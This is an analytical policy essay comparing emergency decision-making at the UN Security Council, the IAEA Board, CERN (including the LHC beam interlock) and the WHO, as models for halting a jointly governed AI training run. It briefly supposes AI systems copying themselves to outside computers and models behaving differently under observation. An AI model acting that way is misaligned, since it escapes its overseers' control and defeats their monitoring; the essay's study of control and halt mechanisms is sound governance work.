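Suffering also sped things up, but by less. An increase of 212 civilian deaths (one standard deviation) raised the hazard by about 67%. Refugees also had an effect, but only after some weeks. The elected members mattered more than most earlier research had assumed. When four or more of them were allied with the country at war, the hazard roughly tripled. When the elected members' general political views were far apart, conflicts entered more slowly.

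Lundgren and Klamberg, by contrast, found that conflicts were more likely to reach the Council's agenda when members had divergent interests in them. They studied 1989 to 2019, when 43 of the 84 countries with armed conflicts came up in formal Council meetings. They argue that calling a meeting takes so little effort that one member that cares enough can bring it about, and a divided Council is more likely to contain such a member. They also criticise earlier studies for treating the permanent members as a bloc. By their measures, Russia and China tend to bring in the Council when their own core interests are at stake, while the three Western members tend to keep it out.

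The three-year average is a poor forecast for an AI project, because twenty-five deaths a year is a low threshold for a distant war and often nobody will have asked the Council to meet. The finding about permanent members is more relevant. Conflicts in which they had a stake waited much longer, even though they have no veto over the agenda. This is a correlation, and the data can't establish its cause, but fear of a later veto or of annoying a powerful ally would be enough to keep other countries from raising the matter. A smaller custodian might likewise hesitate to call for a halt that the largest one was known to oppose.

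### The General Assembly's way round a veto

After the Soviet Union returned to the Council in 1950, the United States and its allies looked for a way to act without the Council. In November the General Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution. Under it, the Assembly may immediately consider a threat to peace if disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. If the Assembly isn't in session, it can hold an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request. A majority of UN members can make the request, and so can any nine members of the Council (originally seven), because the vote counts as procedural and can't be vetoed.

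The Council made such a request on 27 February 2022, two days after Russia's veto. Eleven members voted in favour, and Russia voted against but could not veto this request. The session opened the next day. On 2 March the Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions. The 24-hour rule worked, but it only governs when the Assembly meets, and the resolution came five days after the veto and six days after the invasion began.

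Russia did not withdraw, and the Assembly had no power to make it. Under the Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost anything and recommend measures by a two-thirds majority, but it must refer any question that requires action to the Council. Members promise to "accept and carry out" only the Council's decisions. Uniting for Peace is an Assembly resolution, so it couldn't change these rules.

The founders of an AI project would be writing a new treaty, so they could make a similar override binding. For example, the treaty could let two thirds of the custodians order a halt that one of them had vetoed. The political difficulty is that a country that demanded a veto as a condition of joining would see that this clause took it away.

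### A halt under the Council's rules

When no permanent member objects, the Council can decide within about a day. A project with the same rules could probably decide faster, since its custodians could agree on the wording of a halt order beforehand and vote by secure link. But each representative would usually need instructions from their government, which would be hard to get in the few minutes that the fastest emergencies allow.

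If a permanent member objects, the Council may never reach a decision. This is worst when that member caused the emergency. Under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement. The rule does not cover binding measures under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto action against its own aggression. An AI project could apply the abstention rule to votes on halts. In Forethought's design, this would matter most if the danger arose at an American site, because the United States would lose its majority for that vote and the other members could decide among themselves.

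The Council can also write rules that let a veto impose measures instead of blocking them. Under its 2015 rule on Iran sanctions, a permanent member could use its veto to bring the sanctions back.

Under the UN Charter, members were to sign agreements "as soon as possible" that placed armed forces at the Council's disposal, and to hold air-force units "immediately available" for urgent action. No country has ever signed such an agreement, so the Council depends on whichever governments volunteer to carry out its decisions. If the founders of an AI project left the kill switches to a later agreement, that agreement might never be made either.

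### Would a common danger bring the custodians together?

Wars may be a bad comparison, because in a war some governments want one side to win, whereas an AI system that escaped control would threaten every custodian. The Council's response to the attacks of September 2001 supports this view. All five permanent members had reason to fear terrorism, no government on the Council wanted to defend the attackers, and the Council reached agreement in a day.

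COVID-19 also threatened all five permanent members, but the United States and China still spent months arguing over whether a ceasefire resolution should mention the World Health Organization. The delay did them little harm, because a ceasefire appeal would have done little to protect either country from the disease. They might have settled sooner if the resolution had been the only way to stop the virus. Still, the case shows that governments can fight over blame even when they share a danger. After an AI accident, the custodian whose engineers or data centre seemed responsible would have a similar reason to contest the wording of an order, or the need for one.

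Custodians would also have to believe that the danger was real, and early evidence tends to be ambiguous. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the flaw in Fable 5 was serious, and OpenAI staff looked at an alert that month and let the test continue. Some countries would also lose more than others by stopping. A country that hoped to gain a military lead from the model, or feared that a rival outside the project was about to overtake it, would want stronger proof than a partner who mainly wanted cheap access.

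The Council would probably agree quickly once a common danger was beyond doubt, for example if a model were visibly copying itself to outside computers. But its unanimous vote in September 2001 came the day after the attacks, and a training run has to be halted before it causes harm.

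## The IAEA Board of Governors in nuclear crises

The Security Council's worst delays came from the veto. The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has no veto, so its handling of nuclear crises gives some idea of how fast governments decide when they need only a majority. The IAEA is also the model people most often suggest for AI. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for the most advanced systems, and others have since proposed several versions of an "IAEA for AI".

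The IAEA, based in Vienna, promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its members without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's safeguards, under which they declare their nuclear material and inspectors verify the declarations.

### How the Board meets, votes and responds to a breach

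The Board has 35 members. Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board picks the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference, made up of all IAEA member states, elects 22 others. Each Board member has one vote. Most decisions, including a finding that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, need a simple majority of those voting yes or no.

The chair, any Board member, or the Director General (who heads the agency's staff) can call a meeting. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* normally require 72 hours' notice, but the chair can waive this in exceptional circumstances. A quorum is two thirds of the governors, and abstentions don't count as votes, so a motion can pass with well under half of the Board in favour.

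The Board may not reconsider a rejected proposal for four months unless two thirds of those voting agree. This rule would be dangerous in a training emergency, because custodians who rejected a halt would need to be able to vote again the next day if the evidence changed.

When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the country to correct the breach and reports it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the country still does not comply "within a reasonable time", the Board can suspend assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights. None of these measures switches off a reactor or an enrichment plant (which concentrates the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs use),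 and only the country that runs such a facility can switch it off.

The 1956 Statute does contain two provisions that resemble split custody. The agency must spread any enriched uranium or plutonium it stores over several regions, so that no one country holds a large amount, and must protect it against "forcible seizure". If inspectors find a failing in the agency's own operations, the agency must correct it "forthwith". It therefore has much stronger powers over what it runs than over what its members run. But it never became a large owner of nuclear plants or material, so its famous crises all concern facilities owned by others.

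### North Korea, 1992–94

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The country declared a small quantity of plutonium and claimed to have separated it from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. Plutonium and waste from the same operation should match, because the mix of isotopes in each depends on the history of the fuel, but these did not. Hans Blix, then Director General, compared them to "two gloves which don't match" in his briefing to the Security Council (IAEA, 1993). There had to be more plutonium and more waste than North Korea had declared, but inspectors could not tell from the analysis whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

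The first inconsistencies emerged in July 1992, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). In September two officials visited a building that contained military equipment and appeared to have a single storey. Satellite pictures from another country later revealed a lower storey, hidden by landscaping, that looked like a store for nuclear waste. North Korea refused to let the agency take samples there. After talks in Vienna and a mission to Pyongyang failed, Blix formally demanded a special inspection on 9 February 1993. It was the agency's first such demand for an undeclared site.

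At a meeting already scheduled for that month, the Board called on North Korea on 25 February to grant access and told Blix to report back within a month. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. Blix reported this to the Board on 16 March, and the Board repeated its call at a meeting two days later. On 1 April, the Board voted 28 to 2 to find North Korea in non-compliance and refer the case to the Security Council. That was 51 days after the demand for an inspection and about nine months after the samples first failed to match.

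The referral did not get inspectors into the building. At talks in Pyongyang in September, North Korea would discuss only the agency's alleged bias and demanded an apology, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993). The following May, it hastily unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that meant inspectors could no longer work out the reactor's history. The Board responded on 10 June by suspending all technical assistance except medical aid, and three days later North Korea left the agency, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002).

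North Korea froze the reactor under an October 1994 deal with the United States, in exchange for two modern reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site for eight years to verify the freeze. In December 2002 North Korea announced that the freeze was over. Ten days later it began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out. The Board adopted its next resolution on 6 January. The inspectors were able to report almost at once that the freeze had ended, but the IAEA could not prolong it.

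### Iran, 2002–06

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The IAEA's Director General visited Natanz in February 2003. By November the agency had reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years.

The Board deplored these breaches but avoided the term "non-compliance", which would have obliged it to report Iran to the Security Council. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Iran at the time, and they promised it assistance in return for suspending enrichment (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The negotiations collapsed in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, but left the date of the referral open. Iran resumed enrichment research in January 2006, and the Board met on 2 February and voted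 for referral on 4 February. The Director General's letter to the Security Council, which Annan (2006) passed on as UN Secretary-General, is dated the same day.

The referral came almost three and a half years after the first disclosure, and only part of that delay was due to slow procedure. The Board had plenty of evidence by November 2003, but its European members preferred to hold a finding of non-compliance in reserve as a threat, and Iran suspended much of its enrichment work while they talked. The Board had no power to stop the work itself, so this may have been the best way to get a halt.

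### Iran, 2025–26

The Board reached its next finding much faster, 12 days after receiving the written evidence, though the failures it concerned went back six years. On 31 May 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, sent the Board his reports on Iran, including a comprehensive assessment it had requested the previous November. The Board opened a regular meeting on 9 June and adopted its resolution on 12 June, as the IAEA's chronology shows. Nineteen members voted in favour and three against. The resolution, quoted by Saudi Gazette, found that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. Diplomats said a referral would again need a second resolution, MyJoyOnline reported.

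Early the next morning, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities. An operation on that scale takes much longer than a day to prepare, so the Board's vote is very unlikely to have caused it. Iranian officials nevertheless accused the agency of providing a pretext. On 22 June the United States also bombed three sites.

The Board met quickly both times, though neither meeting could do anything about the bombing. On Friday 13 June, Iran, which had no seat, asked for a meeting with the backing of Russia, China and Venezuela, and Deccan Herald (2025) reported that it would start at ten on Monday morning. According to the agency's notice, Russia made the formal request (IAEA (2025)). After the American strikes, Grossi called an emergency meeting for the following day (MIA's *IAEA chief Grossi calls emergency meeting of nuclear watchdog* (2025)).

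The strikes were a kind of halt imposed by outside force. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the agency, which lost most of its ability to monitor the programme. Iran later let inspectors into undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power station, but not into the bombed ones.

In 2026 the Board repeated the two-stage pattern of 2005–06, but more slowly. It held a special session on 2 March, while American and Israeli forces were striking Iran again. Russia had requested the session on Iran's behalf, according to Shafaqna's *Emergency meeting of IAEA BoG convenes in Vienna*. A resolution in June did not refer Iran to the Security Council, Ynetnews reported. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to ask Grossi to report Iran to the Council (Al-Monitor (2026) quotes the wording). Russia, China and Niger voted against. The referral came almost fifteen months after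 the finding of June 2025, which Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) misdates to June 2026. The article judges action by the Council unlikely, since Russia and China can veto it.

Grossi told the Board on 18 November that Iran had provided no information about its declared material and facilities, or access to them, since the war of June 2025. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to bomb grade, at about 972 pounds (441 kg). Inspectors had therefore been unable for seventeen months to confirm where this material was.

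### Ukraine, March 2022

Russian troops occupied the Chernobyl site on 24 February 2022, the first day of the invasion. Canada and Poland requested a special meeting on Ukraine's behalf, and the Board met on 2 March. The next day it voted 26 to 2, with 5 abstentions, to call on Russia to stop all actions against Ukrainian nuclear sites. Early on 4 March, Russian forces attacked and captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, the largest in Europe.

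Nobody doubted that the soldiers at Chernobyl were Russian, and the two sides had no proposed deal that a vote might jeopardize. The Board took six days to convene and one more to decide, and its decision had no visible effect. Four years later, Ukraine was still on the agenda for the Board's March meeting (IAEA (2026)).

| Case | Gathering evidence | Bargaining | Convening and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
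| North Korea, 1992–93 | 7 months, from the first inconsistencies to the demand for a special inspection | 51 days from that demand to the finding and referral | Met 2 days after the report on North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT |
| Iran, 2002–06 | 15 months, from the disclosure to the report of November 2003 | 22 months to the finding, then 4 more to the referral | 2 days from the opening of the February 2006 meeting to the vote |
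| Iran, 2025–26 | 6 years of disputed questions before the report of 31 May 2025 | 15 months from the finding to the referral | Finding 12 days after the report; emergency meetings within 1 and 3 days |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Almost none | Almost none | Met after 6 days, voted on the 7th |

The columns overlap somewhat. North Korea and Iran controlled the sites inspectors needed to see, so the agency had to negotiate over getting evidence as well as over what to do with it. Even so, convening and voting take up very little of the time in any long case.

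### Accidents and the early-warning system

Accidents raise a simpler problem, because other countries mostly need to know about them. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening.

Governments agreed on a remedy unusually quickly. Experts drafted two conventions in Vienna in under four weeks that summer, and an IAEA conference adopted both on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion. The Convention on Early Notification came into force a month later. It requires any country whose accident could send radiation across a border to notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and to give the time, place and nature of the accident. The other convention sets out how countries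 ask for and provide help.

The agency's Incident and Emergency Centre, which is on call day and night, now handles these messages. Each country names an office that can send and receive alerts at any hour. The centre passes alerts on without asking the Board, because the members agreed to this in advance. When the Board met on 2 March 2026 to discuss the strikes on Iran, Grossi told it that the centre was already at work and had put the regional radiation monitoring network on alert (IAEA (2026)).

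At Fukushima in March 2011, the centre learned of the earthquake within about two hours, and Japan informed it of the nuclear emergency the same day. But the agency depended on Japan for further information, which arrived slowly and with gaps, and it had no mandate to publish its own forecast of how the accident might develop. Its Director General flew to Tokyo a week after the earthquake to ask for more information. The Board did not meet on the accident until 21 March, ten days after it began. Six months later, the members widened the centre's role to include analysis and forecasts.

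None of this delayed the shutdown, because the reactors that were running had stopped automatically within seconds of the earthquake. Their cores, however, stayed hot enough to melt once the cooling failed.

A shared AI project could copy the alert system cheaply. Each custodian country would have a duty office that had to report unexplained agent activity at once. This might have eliminated most of the four-day delay between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery of its own part in the attack. But like the nuclear convention, the system would rely on the country or company at fault to notice the problem and admit it.

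### Would an "IAEA for AI" work as an emergency brake?

The comparison is strongest on inspection. In 1992 a few samples exposed a false declaration that North Korea had good reason to think would go undetected. A technical body that can say with some authority that a set of logs doesn't match a model would be valuable to custodians who distrust one another. The eight-year freeze at North Korea's reactor suggests that such a body could also confirm that a halted site stays halted. Governments that would not believe each other's assurances may believe an inspector's, but not always. Russia and China, for example, condemned the referral of Iran in September 2026 as political.

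AI would be harder to inspect in one respect. Blix pointed out that each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, which is much harder to hide than the plutonium. A stolen copy of a model's weights fits on a few disks and leaves no such waste, although a large training run still needs a conspicuous data centre and a lot of power.

The IAEA is a poor model for an emergency brake. The Board's quickest finding in these cases came 12 days after a report that had taken half a year to prepare, and a finding does not itself halt anything. Even the Board's one-day emergency meeting would be useful only in slower emergencies, and only if the Board could order someone to switch off the training run. An inspected country can also shut inspectors out, as North Korea and Iran both did when their disputes became serious.

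Supporters can reply that these timelines are an unfair guide. The Board was slow because the accused country contested the evidence and controlled access to it, and because the Board had no means of stopping the activity. A project that ran its own data centres would have its own staff and instruments inside them, so it would be more like the IAEA's own operations, where the agency must correct failings "forthwith", than like Natanz.

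The Board's voting rules caused little of the delay in nuclear crises. No member could block a finding, and the Board reached decisions within days whenever a majority wanted one. The fifteen months between the finding on Iran and its referral to the Security Council can't be explained by the time needed to reach a finding, but a majority could have ended that delay at any regular meeting. Members were probably in less of a hurry because they expected a veto at the Security Council, in which case the Council's voting rules caused the delay.

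Governments might not accept the same voting rules for a Board that could itself halt a training run. The United States, Russia and China tolerate being outvoted on the IAEA Board partly because its decisions affect them so little. If a majority of the Board could have shut down an American reactor within hours, the United States would probably have insisted on a veto or a weighted vote in 1956. Forethought's design, in which the project does control the computers, gives the United States 52% of the votes.

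## CERN: how its Council decides and how its collider stops itself

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory founded near Geneva in 1954, runs the machines that its member states share, so when those governments want something stopped, they can give the order to their own staff. The IAEA, by contrast, does not run the reactors that worry its Board. People who want countries to build advanced AI together often propose a "CERN for AI", but CERN has no split custody. Its accelerators are together on the French–Swiss border under one Director-General, and a project with data centres in several countries would probably be slower to stop.

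### The Council and its calendar

CERN's Council governs the organization, and each member state (23 in 2022) has one vote. The Council usually meets in March, June, September and December. Under the rules of procedure CERN adopted in June 2023 (CERN, 2023), the Council's president or any five members can call an extraordinary session at ten days' notice, and the president can waive the notice in cases of extreme urgency.

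Another rule partly undoes this, because members must receive the documents for an urgent decision at least seven days before the session, and the Council can shorten that period only if no member objects. A single government could therefore delay an emergency decision by a week without casting a vote. An AI treaty could easily end up with a similar small veto in its rules on paperwork.

Most Council decisions need a simple majority of the members who vote. Cooperation agreements with other countries, observer status, and the appointment or dismissal of the Director-General need two thirds of all members, which is 16 votes out of 23. For these decisions, abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting against. Stopping an accelerator is not among the decisions that need a special majority, so if only the minimum of 12 delegations attended and all of them voted, seven votes would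 presumably be enough.

### Breaking with Russia

Russia was not a member of CERN but had observer status and a cooperation agreement. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion of Ukraine, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*.

CERN's Council held an extraordinary session 12 days after Russia invaded Ukraine (CERN Courier, *Council responds to Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, 2022). The resolution it considered (CERN, 2022) needed votes from two thirds of all members. According to the resolution, all 23 members had just voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore the invasion, so disagreement about the facts is unlikely to explain the 12-day delay.

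The later steps appear in CERN's *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) and *Two-Hundred-and-Fourteenth Session of the Council* (2023). Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) dates the final vote to the second day of that two-day session.

| Date | Days after the invasion | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2022 | 12 | Council suspends Russia's observer status and rules out new collaborations |
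| 25 March 2022 | 29 | Council suspends joint events, and new contracts for people from Russian and Belarusian institutes |
| 16 June 2022 | 112 | Council declares that it intends to end the agreement with Russia when it expires |
| 15 December 2023 | 659 | Council votes to end the agreements with Russia and Belarus |
| 27 June 2024 | 854 | Cooperation with Belarus ends |
| 30 November 2024 | 1,010 | Cooperation with Russia ends |

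Most of the 1,010 days were the Council's choice. In March 2022 it planned to decide in June whether to suspend the agreements, and asked for an analysis of the consequences. In June it chose to let the Russian agreement expire, but kept the option of changing that decision if the war took a different course. Russia was also supplying parts for the laboratory's next big upgrade. *Highlights of the September Council week and other news* (Gianotti, Bello and colleagues, 2022) lists the cost of making those parts in-house among CERN's new expenses. Custodians who depended on a partner's chips or power stations would have a similar reason to hesitate.

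The agreements normally run for five years and then renew automatically for another five unless one side gives written notice at least six months before the end (CERN, 2023). If the Council had failed to agree, cooperation with Russia would have continued until about the end of 2029.

The break also left out several hundred of the 1,000 scientists, who belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, an international organisation that gets most of its money from the Russian government. The Council suspended some joint activities with the institute in March 2022, but in a separate resolution in June it promised only to review their agreement. That agreement was still active when the one with Russia ended.

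### What the officials can stop without a vote

By 25 March 2022, before the Council had acted on the matter, CERN's managers had in effect suspended all exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia and Belarus. The Council later commended them for it. Letting officials act first and members approve later is much faster than voting beforehand, and it works as long as the officials guess correctly what the members will accept.

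Fabiola Gianotti, the Director-General, who heads CERN's management, imposed a broader stop in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 15 March CERN announced that by 20 March it would limit work on its sites to what safety and security required, according to Research Professional News' *Major facilities have closed their doors to researchers*. Two days after the announcement, Gianotti explained the closure to staff in a webcast, which CERN summarised. About 6,500 people were normally on site each day, according to Elsen (2020), *Status of CERN during gradual Re-start 2020*. That number fell to 600 at most. People began to return on 18 May, 59 days after 20 March, according to CERN's *Gradual and safe restart plan*.

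The accelerators were already off for long-planned maintenance, so the Director-General only had to stop repairs and upgrades. Staff also had a routine to follow. Planning slides from CERN (2020) show that ALICE, one of the large experiments, would go into its usual "winter shutdown" mode. A training project that practised full stops every few months would have a similar routine ready for an emergency.

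CERN's management appears to have decided to end the 2022 running year early and to have informed the Council, although the decision is often described as the Council's. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Ninth Session of the Council* (2022) records presentations on the subject but no vote. Hackaday's *Europe's Energy Squeeze Pushes Large Hadron Collider to Halt Operations* (2022) reports that the Council ratified the plan on 26 September, but the Council did not meet until 29 September. The date of 26 September appears on a revised running schedule, CERN's *LHC Schedule 2022* (2022). An internal Research Board had approved the first version of that schedule.

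EDF, the French electricity supplier, had asked CERN to stop its accelerators early because Europe was short of energy. CERN announced on 30 September that they would stop on 28 November, two weeks ahead of plan, and would run 20% less in 2023. CERN took about two months to carry out the decision because nobody needed it to act faster. On 2 November, it signed an agreement with EDF to deal with more acute shortages. EDF could ask CERN to cut consumption for three to six hours, once a day, at two days' notice, and CERN promised only to try to comply.

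### A beam that needs continuous permission

None of these procedures would protect CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), from its own beams. The LHC sends two beams of protons in opposite directions round a 27 km ring at almost the speed of light, so each lap takes about 90 microseconds. At full design strength, one beam carries roughly 360 megajoules, about the energy of 85 kg of TNT. A stray beam could burn through magnets long before an operator could reach for a button. The LHC is scheduled to be out of service for an upgrade from July 2026 to June 2030 (Lamont, *Updated schedule for CERN's accelerators*), but its protection system is well documented.

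The protection depends on a network called the beam interlock. It connects systems such as the magnets' power supplies, the experiments, and more than 3,600 monitors that detect particles escaping from the beam. Each system sends an electrical signal, called its permit, for as long as it detects safe conditions. Sixteen controllers around the ring collect the permits. According to Todd's *LHC Beam Interlock System*, each controller can handle 20 connected systems, for a total of 320. Of each controller's 20, six concern only the first beam, six only the second, and eight both, so 14 concern each beam.

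A controller combines its permits by a simple rule. If each permit *u* is 1 when present and 0 when absent, the controller's own permit is their product:

*P* = *u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*ₙ

One zero makes the whole product zero, however many other systems report that all is well.

The controllers pass the result on through loops of optical fibre. At Point 6, where the equipment for removing the beam stands, a generator sends a signal that switches on and off ten million times a second. The signal travels through all 16 controllers and back to Point 6, and each controller lets it through only while its own permit is 1. If the signal fails to return, the equipment removes the beam. A broken fibre or a power cut also interrupts the signal, so a failure of the network normally stops the beam too. An ordinary kill switch, by contrast, works only if a message gets through, so someone can disable it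 by cutting the line.

Each beam has two loops, one running clockwise and one anticlockwise. Light in fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so with a single loop, a stop signal from a controller just past Point 6 would take up to 135 microseconds to get round the ring. With two loops, the signal can take the shorter route, which is at most half the ring and takes under 70 microseconds.

Once the signal disappears, fast magnets at Point 6 switch on during the next short gap that operators leave in the beam and deflect the protons out of the ring into a large graphite block. This block, the beam dump, is the only part of the LHC that can take a direct hit from the full beam undamaged. The interlock is meant to respond in about 100 microseconds. Waiting for the gap takes up to one lap and emptying the ring takes another, so the beam is gone within about 280 microseconds, or roughly three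 laps. These are design figures, and they exclude the time a monitor needs to detect the problem.

### Who may ignore an alarm

During tests, a faulty or irrelevant input would stop all work, so operators may mask some inputs, making the controller temporarily ignore them. They can do this only while the beam is too weak to damage equipment. The LHC calculates whether the beam is weak enough from its intensity and energy, and sends the result to every controller. When the beam becomes too strong, the controllers disregard the masks, so nobody has to remember to remove them.

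About half of the inputs can never be masked. Todd notes that the wiring determines which ones, and according to CERN review slides, software cannot change it. A director under pressure to meet a deadline couldn't override a critical alarm from a desk, because someone would have to go to the equipment and rewire it.

Some of these inputs belong to the experiments. *LHCb Beam Interlocks* (Jacobsson, 2009) describes a monitor that protects LHCb, another of the large experiments, with two groups of eight small diamond sensors a few centimetres from the beam. The monitor is connected to an input that no one can mask, so the research group behind one experiment can stop the beam for all the others.

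### False dumps

Each added input is another way to stop the beam by mistake. If *n* inputs each fail independently *λ* times a year, they cause about *nλ* false dumps a year. If all 224 inputs for one beam (16 controllers with 14 each) were in use and each failed once in ten years, there would be about 22 false dumps a year.

Connected systems send each permit twice, through separate hardware, and losing either copy triggers a dump. This makes false alarms about twice as frequent, which CERN accepts because it also makes missing a real alarm much less likely. If one channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing a real alarm, two independent channels have a 1 in a million chance of both missing it. Todd gives the interlock's reliability as "SIL 3", an industrial safety grade that, for equipment in constant use, allows less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,100 years.

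To limit false dumps, the engineers aimed to keep the number of channels that could stop the beam to a minimum. In LHCb's monitor, one of the sums that can set off a dump leaves out some of the eight sensors, so that a dead or noisy one does not distort it. The engineers could tolerate the false dumps that remain because refilling the ring takes about ten minutes and bringing the beams up to full energy takes another 20. Including preparation, recovering from a dump usually takes a few hours.

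### Consent given once

CERN's Council approved the LHC in December 1994. The governments agreed once to build a machine that stops itself, and specialists, not the delegates, then chose the thresholds and wiring. In an emergency, the machine dumps the beam without anyone having to agree, so the decision time is practically zero, however slowly the Council works.

The interlock stops the beam unless every connected system keeps renewing its permission. The agreement on cooperation with Russia had the opposite default and continued unless somebody ended it in time. Some researchers would apply the interlock's principle to AI chips, which would run only on a licence that somebody regularly renewed.

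In the terms used earlier for custodians, *s* is 1 for the LHC, since one input can stop the beam, while *k* includes every input that nobody has masked. A system that withholds its permit can therefore keep the collider off indefinitely. This causes little trouble at CERN. The controllers log each change to the microsecond, so everyone can find out which input stopped the beam. A group that caused needless dumps would lose its own data too, and would soon have to explain itself to the management. If nine governments held the inputs, each would have a standing veto over the project, and a Director-General could not send a technician to fix a government's refusal as if it were a faulty input.

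### Where the comparison is weak

Particles that escape from a beam deposit energy in whatever they hit. Physicists can measure that energy and know roughly how much a magnet can absorb, so a threshold has a clear meaning, and people who distrust each other can check it. Nobody has a comparable measure of danger in an AI training run. Unlike a proton, a model might also learn to behave differently under observation, so a threshold that worked at the start of training could miss the danger later.

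A beam dump also removes the whole hazard, because the graphite block absorbs the beam and leaves nothing dangerous circulating, whereas a stopped training run leaves checkpoints from which a custodian could resume training.

The difference in cost is less clear. If a training run costs $3 billion and lasts 100 days, a day's halt would waste about $30 million, only 1% of the total, and a halt of a few hours would matter as little as a beam dump. A long halt would be expensive. Operators can usually find the cause of a beam dump in the logs and refill the ring the same day, but after a halt in training, the custodians might disagree for weeks about whether there had been any danger, as Anthropic and the US government did over Fable 5.

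## Authority given in advance: the WHO Director-General and the EU's bank resolution board

CERN could rely on sensors to stop its collider. Where no sensor can measure the danger, governments have sometimes authorized one official or a small board in advance to make the decision. The Director-General of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency without a vote of the member states, but no country has to act on the declaration. The EU's Single Resolution Board can sell a failing bank overnight, even if its owners object.

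### How the WHO declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, define a "public health emergency of international concern" as an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event on its territory may qualify. The WHO also collects reports from other sources, and when it asks a government about one, the government has 24 hours to reply.

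The Director-General then consults the affected country. If the two don't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General puts the question to an Emergency Committee of experts he or she has selected. The country may present its case to the committee but may not ask to postpone the meeting. The committee gives advice, and the Director-General decides. The affected country can't veto the decision, and the other members don't vote on it.

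| Emergency | First report to the WHO | Declaration | Days | Emergency Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | 18 April | 25 April | 7 | In favour |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | 13 March | 8 August | 148 | In favour |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January | 30 | Split on 22–23 January, in favour on 30 January |
| Mpox, 2022 | 7 May | 23 July | 77 | Six in favour, nine against |
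| Ebola in the DR Congo and Uganda, 2026 | 5 May | 17 May | 12 | Met two days after the declaration and agreed |

The procedure was essentially the same in all five cases, so it can't explain why one declaration took a week and another almost five months.

### A fast start, then Ebola

American health officials learned of the first H1N1 patients on 13 April 2009 and notified the WHO five days later, according to *Characteristics of and Public Health Emergency Responses to COVID-19 and H1N1 Outbreaks*. The first Emergency Committee in the WHO's history met by teleconference on 25 April. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* notes that this was within 48 hours of the decision to convene it. Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the emergency the same day. The virus was milder than many had feared, and critics accused the WHO of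 frightening governments into buying vaccine they did not need.

Five years later, Guinea's health ministry called the WHO for help on 13 March, and a laboratory in Lyon identified Ebola on 21 March, as *Learning from Ebola Virus* recounts. The epidemic would kill more than 11,000 people. Chan did not convene a committee until 6 August, 146 days after the ministry's call. The formal procedure then took two days, and she declared the emergency on 8 August.

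The WHO delayed even though people there knew by the spring that the outbreak was getting out of control, according to Ashish Jha, who co-chaired a review by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (quoted in LSHTM's *Independent panel of global experts calls for critical reforms*). The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, set up at the WHO's own request, said in May 2015 that it still could not tell why warnings between May and July 2014 had not led to an adequate response (Medical Xpress, *Experts denounce WHO's slow Ebola response*, 2015). In its final report, the panel called the delays in declaring the emergency "significant and unjustifiable" (Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, 2015).

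One explanation is that criticism over the 2009 H1N1 pandemic had made the WHO cautious. *Learning from Ebola Virus* mentions that Chan had been accused of alarmism, and *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* argues that this criticism sped up the WHO's retreat from active outbreak control. *Revisiting the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* lists other suggested reasons, including a fear of damaging the trade of the affected countries, whose governments the WHO had to work with. Drawing on internal documents and interviews, Honigsbaum (2017) argues instead in *Between Securitisation and Neglect* that by 2014 the WHO had come to regard Ebola as a neglected tropical disease, so its system for sorting threats gave the outbreak a low priority.

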